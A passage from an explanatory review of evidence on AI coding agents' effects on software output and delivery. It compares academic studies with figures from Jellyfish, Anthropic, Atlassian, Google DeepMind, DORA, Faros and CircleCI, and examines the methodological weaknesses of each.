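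In support, they point out that projects were still adding more code in months when someone edited the Cursor files. This is weak evidence of a lasting benefit, because a month with such an edit has at least one commit by definition, while other months may have none.

Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found that individuals were still making about twice as many commits five to seven months after adopting an interactive agent. This may be partly because they followed people rather than projects. If a developer uses Cursor to finish one program quickly and then starts another, the developer's total stays high while activity on the first project falls back. The tools also differed. Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025, and the project data end in August 2025, before the models that coincided with larger gains for Claude Code users.

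### Adding an agent where developers already have an AI editor

Many teams considering an autonomous agent already use AI in their code editor. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, examined whether adding an agent still makes these teams faster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs.) They dated adoption from the first pull request by an agent such as Codex or Devin, and included only projects with at least ten pull requests by agents.

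They then divided the projects into 401 with no trace of an AI editor and 117 that had used Cursor, Windsurf or Copilot before adopting the agent. They compared each group with projects that had the same history of AI use. The table shows the average changes after adoption beside those for Cursor, which the researchers estimated with largely the same method. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

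| | Cursor adopters | Agent adopters with no AI editor | Agent adopters with an earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Comparison projects | 1,380 | 606 | 73 |
| Commits | +3% (n.s.) | +36% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (n.s.) |
| SonarQube warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (n.s.) | +8% (n.s.) | −1% (n.s.) |

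Projects without an AI editor became much more active when they adopted an agent, and six months later they were still adding more lines of code than expected. In projects where developers already had an AI editor, commits rose slightly at first, but the increase soon disappeared. The average rise for that group was 3%, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The difference between the two groups is still unlikely to be due to chance.

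The gap may be due to project size and popularity rather than earlier use of AI, because the projects that already had an AI editor were also larger and more popular. Their median number of pull requests was 740, compared with 122 in the other group. A large project may merge agents' work slowly because it has more users to protect and stricter reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this limited the gains.

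If the result holds more widely, it weakens the case for adding up the effects of successive tools, as Demirer and colleagues did to reach 180%, because developers might have done some of the autonomous agents' work with an interactive agent. The result is easier to reconcile with Sarkar's, because the companies he studied moved from Cursor's older features to an interactive agent, while many of the projects with an AI editor could already use an interactive agent and added an autonomous one.

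Complexity rose in both groups, so code in projects with an AI editor became harder to maintain without any measurable gain in speed. But complexity in those projects was already unusually high two months before the agent's first pull request, so the agent can't have caused all of it. Comments, which explain code to other developers, took up a 22% larger share of lines in the same projects. They may have made the extra complexity a little easier to handle.

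### Copilot and the growth of coordination

Bringing AI-assisted code into a project took extra work even before agents existed. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, studied Copilot in 2021 and 2022, when it was an autocomplete tool. GitHub gave them the share of each project's contributors who used Copilot each month. They compared 4,491 projects that used it with 3,146 whose developers worked in editors that couldn't run it.

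Projects using Copilot merged 5.9% more pull requests, partly because more people contributed and partly because each person contributed more. However, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 8%, and the number of comments per pull request rose by 6.5%. The number of pull requests merged within three days still rose by 4.1%. A project that used to merge 100 pull requests a month, 50 of them within three days, would now merge about 106, with 52 of them within three days.

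Core developers, who can merge code, did much of the extra review. More of them reviewed pull requests, and each reviewed more. They also wrote more code, which raised their share of merged pull requests from roughly 83% to 88%. Pull requests from occasional contributors took longer to merge relative to the project's average. Song and colleagues argue that Copilot helps newcomers write code but doesn't teach them how the project works, so established members have to explain what doesn't fit.

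They found no decline in quality relative to the amount of work. The number of bug reports rose, but not per merged pull request. Maintainers still have more bugs to deal with, just as they have more pull requests to reject when more arrive and the rejection rate stays the same.

### What happens to pull requests written by agents

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests that coding agents opened in 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025. Maintainers merged 77% of them. The merge rate was 90% for Codex, 76% for Claude Code, 69% for Copilot, 54% for Cursor and 38% for Devin.

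Codex wrote nearly two thirds of the pull requests, and without it the overall merge rate would have been about 55%. The rates don't show which agent writes the best code, because people give agents different jobs and may discard bad drafts before anyone opens a pull request. The amount of work for maintainers does vary by agent. For every 10 of Devin's pull requests that maintainers merged, they turned down about 16, and someone had to look at the rejected ones too.

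Merge rates stayed fairly stable from the first agent-written pull request in a project to the latest. This may be because maintainers and agents did not get better at working together, or because people gave agents harder tasks as they gained confidence. Agents mostly did repetitive, clearly defined work, and narrow tasks generally had higher and steadier merge rates than tasks that required knowledge of the wider project.

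Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. They found that the agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to contain commits that introduced bugs, or less likely. This is consistent with the findings on complexity, since correct code can be hard to read. The comparison covers only code that maintainers had agreed to merge, sometimes after corrections, so it doesn't show that agents' first drafts are as good as people's.

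*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) analysed 25,264 agent-written pull requests in 2,361 projects from May to July 2025. Most often, a single developer oversaw the agent's work by reviewing it, correcting it or both. In 42% of projects, fewer than one in 20 contributors were involved in agents' pull requests.

This was a light burden for most projects at the time. The median project received only one or two agent-written pull requests in the three months, although a few projects received so many that the average was nearly 11. At that volume, the typical open-source project would not have developed the review queues that Chen and Stratton found in firms. But a project that relies on one overseer has little spare capacity to handle more. If that person also gave the agent the task, nobody else may check whether the task made sense.

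Raida counted the people involved, not the hours they spent. A reviewer who approves a change after a glance and one who spends an afternoon rewriting it can each count as one overseer, so these figures show who checked the changes but not how thoroughly.

### Adopters choose when to adopt

People may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which weakens all the before-and-after comparisons. This is somewhat less of a problem for Sarkar's comparison because Cursor set the launch date.

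He and colleagues matched projects on recent growth as well as size, and found no significant difference between adopters and comparison projects from six to two months before adoption. This accounts for projects that were already speeding up, but not for projects that decided to start a rewrite and install Cursor in the same week. Demirer and colleagues found a similar brief jump in commits after people adopted Docker, which has no AI, so some of the early burst among Cursor adopters may not have been caused by Cursor.

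Other checks suggest that the effect on the code is real. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who had edited Cursor's files made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor was responsible. The main results also held, though more weakly, when He and colleagues looked only at months with at least ten commits, so inactivity in small projects does not fully explain them.

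Agarwal and colleagues used similar matching, but it worked less well. In some months before adoption, warnings and complexity already differed significantly between adopters and comparison projects, which the researchers acknowledge as a concern. They also count a project as an adopter only once an agent has opened a pull request, so the first month always includes some activity. The later months are therefore better evidence of a lasting change in speed.

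Besides using projects whose editors couldn't run Copilot, Song and colleagues used whether a developer's past collaborators had adopted it on other projects as an instrumental variable. A developer whose former colleagues use Copilot is more likely to try it, for reasons that may be unrelated to how busy the current project is. This approach gave results in the same direction. It would fail if past collaborators tended to become busy at the same time, for example because they all work in a fast-growing field.

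The studies of agents' pull requests don't estimate the effect of adoption. A merge rate of 77% reflects which tasks people chose to give an agent, and it can't show whether they would have finished those tasks sooner on their own.

It is also getting harder to find projects that don't use agents. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Agentic Much?* that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted them by February 2026. Only 12% of the projects had traces of agents in their files, so searching files alone would miss almost half of the adopters even on the lower estimate. Developers can also switch off the labels that agents add to commits. If these hidden users end up in the comparison group, the gains in speed and the increases in complexity will both look smaller than they are.

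## Gains reported by tool makers, analytics firms and AI labs

Outside researchers are finding it harder to tell who uses coding agents, but the companies that sell or monitor the tools can see this in their own records. The Harvard study and the MIT and Wharton study depend on confidential company data. GitHub's claim that Copilot makes developers 55% faster comes from a randomised trial, though only of freelancers writing one small program. But most of the figures companies publish themselves rest on weaker comparisons, and a company can choose which results to release.

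### Jellyfish's comparison of heavy and light users

Jellyfish, which supplied the data for the Harvard study, has also published much larger gains. Its *2025 AI Metrics in Review* presents an analysis it did with OpenAI, which sells Codex. As the share of engineers using AI goes from 0% to 100%, merged pull requests per engineer rise 113%, from 1.36 to 2.9. Median cycle time, measured from a developer's first commit to the merge, falls from 16.7 hours to 12.7.

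Jellyfish's *From Hype to Impact* describes a chart that plots companies by how often their engineers use AI and how many pull requests each engineer merges. Jellyfish fitted a trend line to the chart and concluded that organisations going from zero to full adoption "can expect a 2X increase". The line compares different companies, so no company necessarily went through this change. Chen and Stratton instead follow the same firms before and after they adopt agents.

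| | Jellyfish's own analysis | Chen and Stratton, November version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | companies where everyone uses AI with companies where nobody does | firms before and after adopting agents, relative to firms yet to adopt |
| Pull requests | +113% per engineer | +35.7% |
| Time | cycle time −24% | review time per pull request +56.1% |
| Finished work | no figure | resolved issues +13.7%, borderline significant |

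An invented example shows how the first kind of comparison can produce the larger number. Before AI, engineers at a start-up each merge two pull requests a week, because their changes are small and one colleague can approve them. Engineers at a bank each merge one, because every change goes through several checks. Then everyone at the start-up starts using AI and their rate rises to 2.4, while the bank bans AI and stays at one. The start-up now merges 140% more pull requests per engineer than the bank. But its own rate has risen only 20%, and the rest of the gap existed before it used AI.

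Real companies probably differ in this way. AI works better on new programs than on old ones, and new programs also take less time to change. A company with impatient managers may buy new tools early and also merge code quickly.

The gap between Jellyfish's 113% and Chen and Stratton's 35.7% also has a more innocent cause. Jellyfish compares full use with no use, while Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers never open an agent. Briefly's *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output*, which summarizes a later Jellyfish study of more than 700 companies, puts median adoption of AI tools at 63%. If 63% of the engineers at Chen and Stratton's adopting firms used agents and the others gained nothing, a 35.7% rise for the firm would mean a rise of about 57% for each user, half of Jellyfish's figure. If only 40% used agents, the rise for each user would be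 about 89%, and most of the gap would disappear. Differences in how many engineers use the tools could therefore explain much of the gap, and differences between the companies would have to explain the rest.

Another problem is that Jellyfish's measure of adoption depends partly on how much time engineers spend coding. In the later study, companies with the highest adoption merged 2.2 pull requests per engineer per week, compared with 1.12 at low-adoption companies. High adoption means that at least 75% of engineers use AI coding tools on three or more days a week. An engineer who spends three days a week in meetings and codes on the other two will rarely meet that threshold, however good the tool is, and will also merge fewer pull requests. So companies whose engineers spend most of their time coding will tend to score higher on both adoption and output.

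In its August 2026 report on engineering trends, which covers 276,000 engineers at more than 1,300 companies, Jellyfish sorts individual developers' weeks into ten groups by the number of tokens used (the units of text that AI models process). Weeks with more tokens have more merged pull requests, though the increase levels off in the highest groups. But a developer who takes most of a week off uses few tokens and merges little code that week, so some of the pattern would appear even if AI had no effect.

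Jellyfish acknowledges in that report that all its comparisons are "correlational rather than causal". Platform Engineering (2026), in an account of a talk by Arcolano, likewise writes that full adoption "correlates with" about twice as many merged pull requests. The evidence supports that wording, but not the promise that a company "can expect" to double its output.

Agents also make pull requests per engineer harder to interpret. According to the August report, agents account for 48% of pull requests at the top adopters. Jellyfish counts a pull request as an agent's if an agent opened it or made any of its commits, so the 48% includes work that people and agents shared. An agent that splits one job into four pull requests also inflates the count.

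Heavy users of AI have shorter cycle times, but Chen and Stratton found that reviews became longer after firms adopted agents. Both can be true if the companies most eager to adopt AI already had quick reviews. The two measures also cover different parts of the work. Cycle time starts at the first commit, so if an agent writes a whole feature before anyone commits, the recorded time can fall even though review takes longer. Replacing human reviewers with AI can't explain much of the difference, because the median company in the August report merged only 0.7% of its pull requests without any human review.

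Jellyfish also found that bug fixes made up 9.5% of pull requests at companies with high adoption and 7.5% at companies with low adoption. Combined with the figures for all pull requests, this would mean about 2.7 times as many bug fixes per engineer at high-adoption companies. The extra fixes may be clearing old backlogs or repairing faults that AI introduced, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

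Jellyfish can profit from good results for AI as well as bad ones, because large gains give managers a reason to adopt more AI and to pay for software that tracks its use, cost and results.

### How Jellyfish presented the Harvard paper

When Jellyfish announced the preliminary version, it told customers that the study had found no significant increase in "features shipped" and no visible shift towards higher-value work. "Features shipped" is a loose description, since Chen and Stratton count resolved issues and epics. The announcement also warned readers that they might be missing the bigger picture if they tracked only pull requests and cycle time, the two measures on which Jellyfish's own results look best.

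Jellyfish said business results had not caught up "yet", which implies that they will. It gave five possible reasons for the gap: coding may not be what limits delivery; developers may spend the time they save on testing or clearing up old code; it may be too early to see the effect; the work itself may be changing; or companies may be using AI mainly on low-risk jobs such as old bugs. Chen and Stratton's later results on review support the first reason, and their higher November estimate for resolved issues may support the third.

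Jellyfish cited its earlier finding that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average as evidence that the work is changing. However, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the average size of pull requests after firms adopted agents. Developers may choose AI for their larger jobs, which would make AI-assisted pull requests bigger than the others even if AI hadn't made any of them bigger. This is the same problem as in comparing heavy and light users, but within a company.

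Jellyfish also wrote that pull requests were moving through companies' pipelines faster. By August, Chen and Stratton had found that they were moving more slowly through review. Jellyfish advised companies to accept more risk and use AI for their most important work, but the study did not test whether firms that do so finish more.

### Anthropic's figures for its own staff

Anthropic compares its engineers with their own past. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, after Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. (The essay's introduction instead gives the eightfold rise relative to 2021–2025, a period that includes part of the climb.)

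Claude probably caused most of the increase, given the timing, but lines of code are a poor measure of what the company gained. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figure was calculated without a comparison group, and a growing company's staff and projects also change over two years.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. If total output is eight times the 2024 level, the other 20% could be up to 1.6 times everything engineers merged in 2024. People who had handed most of their coding to Claude were probably not also typing more than before. Anthropic says the remainder includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's work that its records fail to identify. The total therefore includes many lines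 that took people little effort.

A high AI share of code can also coincide with no productivity gain. If a developer used to write all 200 lines for a password reset button and Claude now writes 160 of them, the AI share rises from zero to 80% while the amount of code stays the same. Whether the developer finishes sooner depends on how long it takes to instruct Claude and check its work.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

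In an earlier survey, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a much smaller productivity gain of 50% in late 2025, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. The models improved between the two surveys, but the later one covered research teams rather than engineers, so the jump from 1.5 times to four times in a few months is not a reliable measure of progress.

Anthropic gives one example closer to a delivery measure. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface other programs use to access its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says it would not otherwise have been done, so the four years should not be counted as time saved. The benefit is fewer errors for customers, and its size depends on how much trouble those errors had been causing.

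Like the Harvard study, Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code. A company that sells coding agents has little reason to invent such a problem, so this admission is more credible than the productivity figures. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change for defects before it can merge. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That would be a useful gain in quality, though the figure leaves out false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

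Claude's success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic used AI models to read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge their outcomes. Among sessions in which people in software-related jobs produced code, 89% were at least partly successful. Only 34% met a stricter standard that also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Some of the other sessions may have succeeded without leaving such evidence. Anthropic could not see whether people later used the code, and it had no similar sessions without AI for comparison, so neither figure measures how much time Claude saved.

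Anthropic benefits from reporting large gains because it sells Claude. *When AI builds itself* also argues that governments and AI companies should prepare for AI that designs its own successors, and rapid gains inside Anthropic strengthen that argument. However, the company published its figures with the main objections to them, which few vendors do.

### Atlassian's falling time savings

Unusually for a software company, Atlassian publicised a steep fall in the time that respondents to its latest survey say AI saves them. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* ("Time savings from AI in software development are falling", 2026) reports that Atlassian questioned more than 1,100 practitioners and about 400 managers. Of the practitioners, 87% agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster. But 25% of developers said it saved them at least ten hours a week,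 down from 68% a year earlier. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) gives the new figure as 26%.

Chance can't explain a fall of that size, because the margin of error with 1,100 randomly chosen respondents would be less than three percentage points. A change in who answered could explain it, since Atlassian (2025) surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries and did not follow the same people into 2026. Developers may also have changed their idea of a normal week after another year of using AI.

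Earlier answers had risen just as sharply. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle) states that 38% of developers reported saving any time with AI in 2024, and 99% in 2025. Tools improved throughout these years, so it is unlikely that the real saving went from rare to almost universal and then shrank. The surveys are better evidence of how developers felt about AI than of how many hours it saved.

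The 68% figure is surprising given Atlassian's own finding, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026). In a 40-hour week, 16% is less than six and a half hours, so even a tool that did all the coding instantly could not save ten. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) asked about savings across the whole working week, which could include time spent looking up information or writing documents. But most developers would still have had to save several hours a week outside coding to reach ten.

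In the 2026 answers, according to Inside IT, 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code, 51% reported losing time searching for information, and 50% reported losing time in meetings. The extra review work is consistent with the longer reviews in the Harvard study. Developers were losing time to searches and meetings long before AI, and faster coding does not fix either problem.

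Inside IT also reports that 72% of respondents experience more friction in development than before AI. InfoQ, probably describing the same question, reports that 28% experience noticeably less friction. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 72% may include everyone who noticed little or no change. If so, fewer than 72% think AI has made things worse.

Harris (2026), in *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*, presents the survey under a headline about developers shipping software "at record pace", but the survey did not count releases or finished work.

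Atlassian has a commercial interest in the disappointing result. It sells Jira and other tools for planning and sharing work and, according to SiliconANGLE, has built its AI strategy around the work developers do besides coding. Commenting on the survey, Andrew Boyagi, its customer technology chief, said that speeding up a single task doesn't improve the whole system. Yet for Rovo Dev, its own coding tool, Atlassian reports pull requests and developer time saved, saying its data are strongest on those measures. As the maker of Jira, it is better placed than almost anyone to report whether teams that use Rovo Dev also resolve more issues.

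### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

In October 2026, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published an assessment of its own progress, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. It concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, but was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) nevertheless cites safety report figures showing that AI produced more than 75% of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. If research had sped up in proportion to AI's share of the code, the acceleration would have been obvious. An AI lab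 also has to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results, so writing code faster shortens only part of the process.

On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster launches. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

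The two statements could both be true. The safety report came out with Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November, and the interview came after all four. AI could also have contributed a lot to the newest models while the overall pace of research stayed close to its earlier trend, for instance if improvements were becoming harder to find.

The company also had reason to emphasize different things in the two settings. In a safety report, rapid acceleration would be a warning sign that might call for stricter precautions, so the company has a reason to set a high bar before declaring it. The same acceleration would appeal to investors reading about it in a newspaper. The report deserves more weight because it assesses the question directly and presents findings that others can examine, whereas Kavukcuoglu did not estimate how much slower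 the work would have been without AI.

The launch schedule isn't enough to make that estimate. The four models Google launched in five weeks may be several products from one round of research. Its parent company, Alphabet, also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and more computing power would have allowed faster launches even if AI had written none of the code.

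## Industry measurements of delivery speed and stability

Most figures that companies publish about their own AI tools cover work only until the code is merged, so they don't show whether it works in production. DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, surveys thousands of people about how often their teams deploy software and how often those deployments fail. The companies Faros and CircleCI publish related figures from records their products collect.

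### DORA's surveys

DORA's latest report, *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), gives managers a method for calculating the financial return on AI. DORA says it also covers the dip in productivity that can follow a new rollout. InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) describes the report as a follow-up to the 2025 survey report, which remains DORA's main evidence on how AI relates to delivery.

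DORA combines its five measures into two scores, one for throughput (lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time) and one for instability (the change fail rate and the rework rate). Respondents choose from broad ranges to describe the application they work on. In 2025, 24.4% reported a lead time of less than a day, and 16.2% said they deployed on demand, several times a day. A team that cut its lead time from six days to two would still give the same answer, because both fall between a day and a week.

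In its 2024 report, DORA linked every 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. For its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Unlike in 2024, those who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput, but they also reported higher instability.

In a hypothetical example of that combination, a team deploys 20 times a month and two deployments fail. With AI it deploys 24 times, but the failure rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, so three fail. The team now makes 21 successful deployments instead of 18, but has 50% more failures to fix. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a failure does. For a bank's payment system, the harm from one more failure may far outweigh the benefit of three more successful deployments.

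The effects in the 2025 survey are modest. None of the ten on DORA's chart is much above 0.2 standard deviations, a shift that would move a median team to about the 58th percentile. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the result was "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement".

DORA suggests that teams have adapted to working faster with AI, but the systems around them have not yet done so. That may be right, but the researchers also changed how they measured AI adoption and its effects between the two surveys, which could explain some of the reversal.

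### What the survey answers can show

DORA's 2025 score for AI adoption combines survey answers about how much people relied on AI at work over the previous three months, how often they turned to it when they had a problem, and how much they trusted the quality of its output. Including trust makes the results harder to interpret because someone whose team deploys smoothly has fewer reasons to distrust AI-written code. Good delivery could therefore raise the adoption score, rather than AI adoption improving delivery.

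The score is also weak evidence about agents, because 61% of survey respondents never had AI work in the background without direct oversight. The findings mostly apply to people who used chat, autocomplete and closely supervised tools in mid-2025.

Still, DORA's method has an advantage over asking people how much time AI saves them. More than 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, and 59% thought it had improved their code, but DORA estimated instability by comparing answers about AI with separate answers about deployments. Respondents therefore didn't have to guess how the work would have gone without AI, which METR's developers got wrong.

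DORA's central conclusion is that AI helps well-run organisations and adds to the troubles of badly run ones. The foreword to its 2025 report describes a pilot at Adidas in which teams that could test and release their work independently gained 20% to 30% on measures including commits, pull requests and the speed of delivering features. Teams whose code depended closely on the company's central business software gained little or nothing. This is plausible, since a developer who has to wait for another team's system gains little from writing code sooner. But the evidence comes from a single pilot, and the teams differed in more than how they tested and released their work.

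Faros disputes the idea that good foundations protect a company. *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that Faros' high-performing customers are seeing the same problems after coding as everyone else. Faros says the results differ because surveys capture how developers feel, while its own data records what their systems do. This is a little unfair to DORA, which also asks about deployments. Companies that pay for engineering analytics may also be too similar for differences in their foundations to show up clearly.

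### Faros and the doubling of pull requests

Faros sells software that analyses engineering teams' records, including to measure how AI tools affect their work. In July 2025 it published results for more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Faros' *Lab vs. Reality* describes the data as covering up to two years. Developers on teams with high AI adoption completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. These teams also had 91% longer review times, 154% bigger pull requests and 9% more bugs per developer.

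If these averages can be combined, developers on high-adoption teams merged about five times as much code to complete 21% more tasks. Larger pull requests alone could explain the slower reviews, because review time rose by less than the amount of code per pull request. Chen and Stratton found that review time rose 49% in August without a significant change in average pull request size, so reviews at the firms they studied must have slowed for some other reason. The 9% rise in bugs is less worrying when compared with the 21% rise in tasks, because the number of bugs per completed task was about 10% lower.

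In *New research shows AI-assisted coding isn’t moving delivery*, Bowley reports that lead time and change failure rate were flat in the same data, and that Faros found no measurable effect for whole companies. Bowley takes this as further evidence that AI coding tools don't meaningfully improve productivity, because coding was not the bottleneck.

Delivery measures can stay flat even when developers get more done. Lead time measures how long a change takes to reach production, not how many changes get there, so a team could finish 21% more tasks with no change in lead time. A flat failure rate is a good result when the number of pull requests has nearly doubled. The lack of an effect across whole companies is stronger evidence against a productivity gain, but dilution could explain it. If a quarter of a company's developers were on high-adoption teams and the rest gained nothing, a 21% gain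 on those teams would raise the company's total by about 5%, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

Faros has since analysed data from 22,000 developers and changed its conclusion. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* now compares the two years' results, describing delivery as "flat" in the first year and improving, but with drawbacks, in the second. In the 2026 figures, AI is associated with 66.2% more epics per developer, but also with a 441% increase in review time and a 242.7% increase in incidents per pull request.

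Of the results in this section, those from 2026 are the most favourable on finished work and the most alarming on failures. A team that used to have one incident for every 100 pull requests would now have more than three, and its total would rise further if it also merged more pull requests. Chen and Stratton have no data on outages, so their finding that bug reports did not increase does not contradict this. But the rise could also come from companies recording incidents more carefully. The gain in epics calls for caution too, because teams decide how large an epic is, and Chen and Stratton found no significant increase when they followed firms before and after adoption.

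Faros also reports that 31.3% more pull requests are merging without any review, and concludes that the checks meant to precede a merge are often not enforced. However, if the total number of merged pull requests rose by more than 31.3%, the share that skipped review fell.

### CircleCI and the gap between branches

CircleCI sells a continuous integration service, which builds and tests a program automatically whenever a developer uploads a change. Each run is called a workflow. The service records which branch each workflow ran on, so CircleCI can compare activity on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, with activity on the main branch.

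CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million workflow runs from 1 to 28 September 2025. It includes only projects with at least two contributors and workflows that ran at least five times in those four weeks. The table shows how the number of daily runs changed from the year before.

| Position among CircleCI's users | All branches | Feature branches | Main branch |
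|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +4.3% | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| 90th percentile | +47.2% | +49.3% | +1.0% |
| 95th percentile | +96.8% | +85.1% | +26.2% |

CircleCI concludes that fewer than one team in 20 can absorb the extra code without slowing down. But each figure in the table must compare a position in this year's ranking with the same position in last year's, which a different team may have held. The figures can't follow the same teams from year to year, because any one team's growth across all branches must lie between its growth on feature branches and its growth on main, and the 96.8% for all branches in the bottom row is higher than both.

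CircleCI also reports that average throughput rose 59%, compared with 4.3% for the median. A few very heavy users can push up an average. The busiest organisation, which makes AI-powered software, ran about 136,000 workflows a day, or roughly 13% of all runs in the data.

CircleCI uses "throughput" to mean the number of workflow runs, not deployments. Bowley argues in *More code, less delivery* that the term makes no sense for feature branches, because work there has not yet been delivered. Suppose an agent builds the reset button, uploads a draft that fails a test, and needs three more attempts to fix it. CircleCI records four runs on the feature branch and one on main for a single button. The median team has a similar ratio, with 3.9 feature-branch runs for every run on main. An agent that uploads its work more often raises the number of feature-branch runs without writing any more features.

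Runs on main are a better but still rough guide to delivery. A team that combines several changes before merging them will have fewer runs for the same work. Civil engineering had the highest median number of runs of any industry, and CircleCI thinks much of the activity there consists of small, routine jobs such as checking structured data.

### Failed tests and unfinished work

In September 2025, 70.8% of workflow runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. CircleCI suggests that code quality is starting to suffer. A failed run differs from a failed deployment in DORA's metrics, though, because it often means a test caught a fault before it reached customers.

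CircleCI estimates that a team making five changes a day would lose 250 hours a year if its success rate fell from 90% to 70%, assuming one extra failure each working day and an hour to recover from each. But 90% is the rate CircleCI recommends, and the actual rate in 2023 and 2024 was in the mid-80s. The hour is the time until the next successful run, and people may not spend all of it working on the failure. CircleCI sells tools for catching such failures earlier, so a large estimate of the time lost helps its business.

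The success rate has since improved to 76.7%, according to CircleCI's second-quarter update, which compares March 2026 with March 2025. Over that year, median activity rose 7.7% on feature branches and did not change on the main branch.

The latest figures come from more than 22 million workflows in August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an article in CircleCI's newsletter, reports that the number of workflows active on a typical day had risen since the first quarter by 40% on feature branches and 17% on main. Broken builds took less time to fix. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day, so the typical project was not merging changes any faster. The 17% rise on main suggests that more code was reaching it in total, though the rise may only reflect new CircleCI customers.

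Confident Commit suggests that teams are using AI to start more work rather than to finish it sooner, and uses Little's Law to explain the consequence. In a stable system:

average time per change = average number of changes in progress ÷ average number finished per week

A team that finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress takes an average of two weeks to finish each one. If agents let the team work on 40 at once but it still finishes 10 a week, each change takes an average of four weeks. Little's law does not explain why the team can't finish more than 10 a week.

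The same law gives a rough estimate of the review queues implied by Faros' 2025 figures. If a team merges 98% more pull requests and each spends 91% longer in review, the number in review rises to about 3.8 times what it was, for example from 10 to 38.

### Failures after release, and what caused them

DORA's survey answers about failed deployments and Faros' incident counts cover what happens after deployment, a stage the randomised trials did not reach. A tool that made developers faster but caused twice as many outages could have done well in those trials. Both DORA and Faros find signs of more failures at this stage, which is worth investigating, although neither can show that AI is responsible.

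DORA surveyed each group of people once, so it can't tell whether the failures or the AI came first. A team with frequent outages might turn to AI to write urgent repairs, and would then report both high AI use and high instability. Or a start-up's founders might be in a hurry, which could lead it to deploy often, tolerate faults and adopt new tools readily.

Faros compares teams that had their own reasons for adopting AI early. CircleCI does not sort teams by AI use in its reports. It attributes the growth in activity to AI because activity and AI use grew at the same time, but some of the growth in activity could come from customers automating more of their checks. Among the 20 organisations with the most main-branch activity, about a third of workflows started from something other than a developer's upload, such as a schedule.

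A stronger test would compare early and late adopters' deployments and incidents over time, as Chen and Stratton did for code and resolved issues. Faros' records go back far enough to do this for at least some of its customers.

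## Why output and delivery measures diverge

Code can grow faster than finished work for several reasons, and each would affect the data differently. In the Harvard study's November figures, as Woodruff reports them, most of the gap lies between the pull request and the resolved issue. Lines of code rose 44%, pull requests 35.7% and resolved issues 13.7%. Firms therefore wrote about 27% more code for each issue they resolved, because pull requests were about 6% longer and each resolved issue took about 19% more of them.

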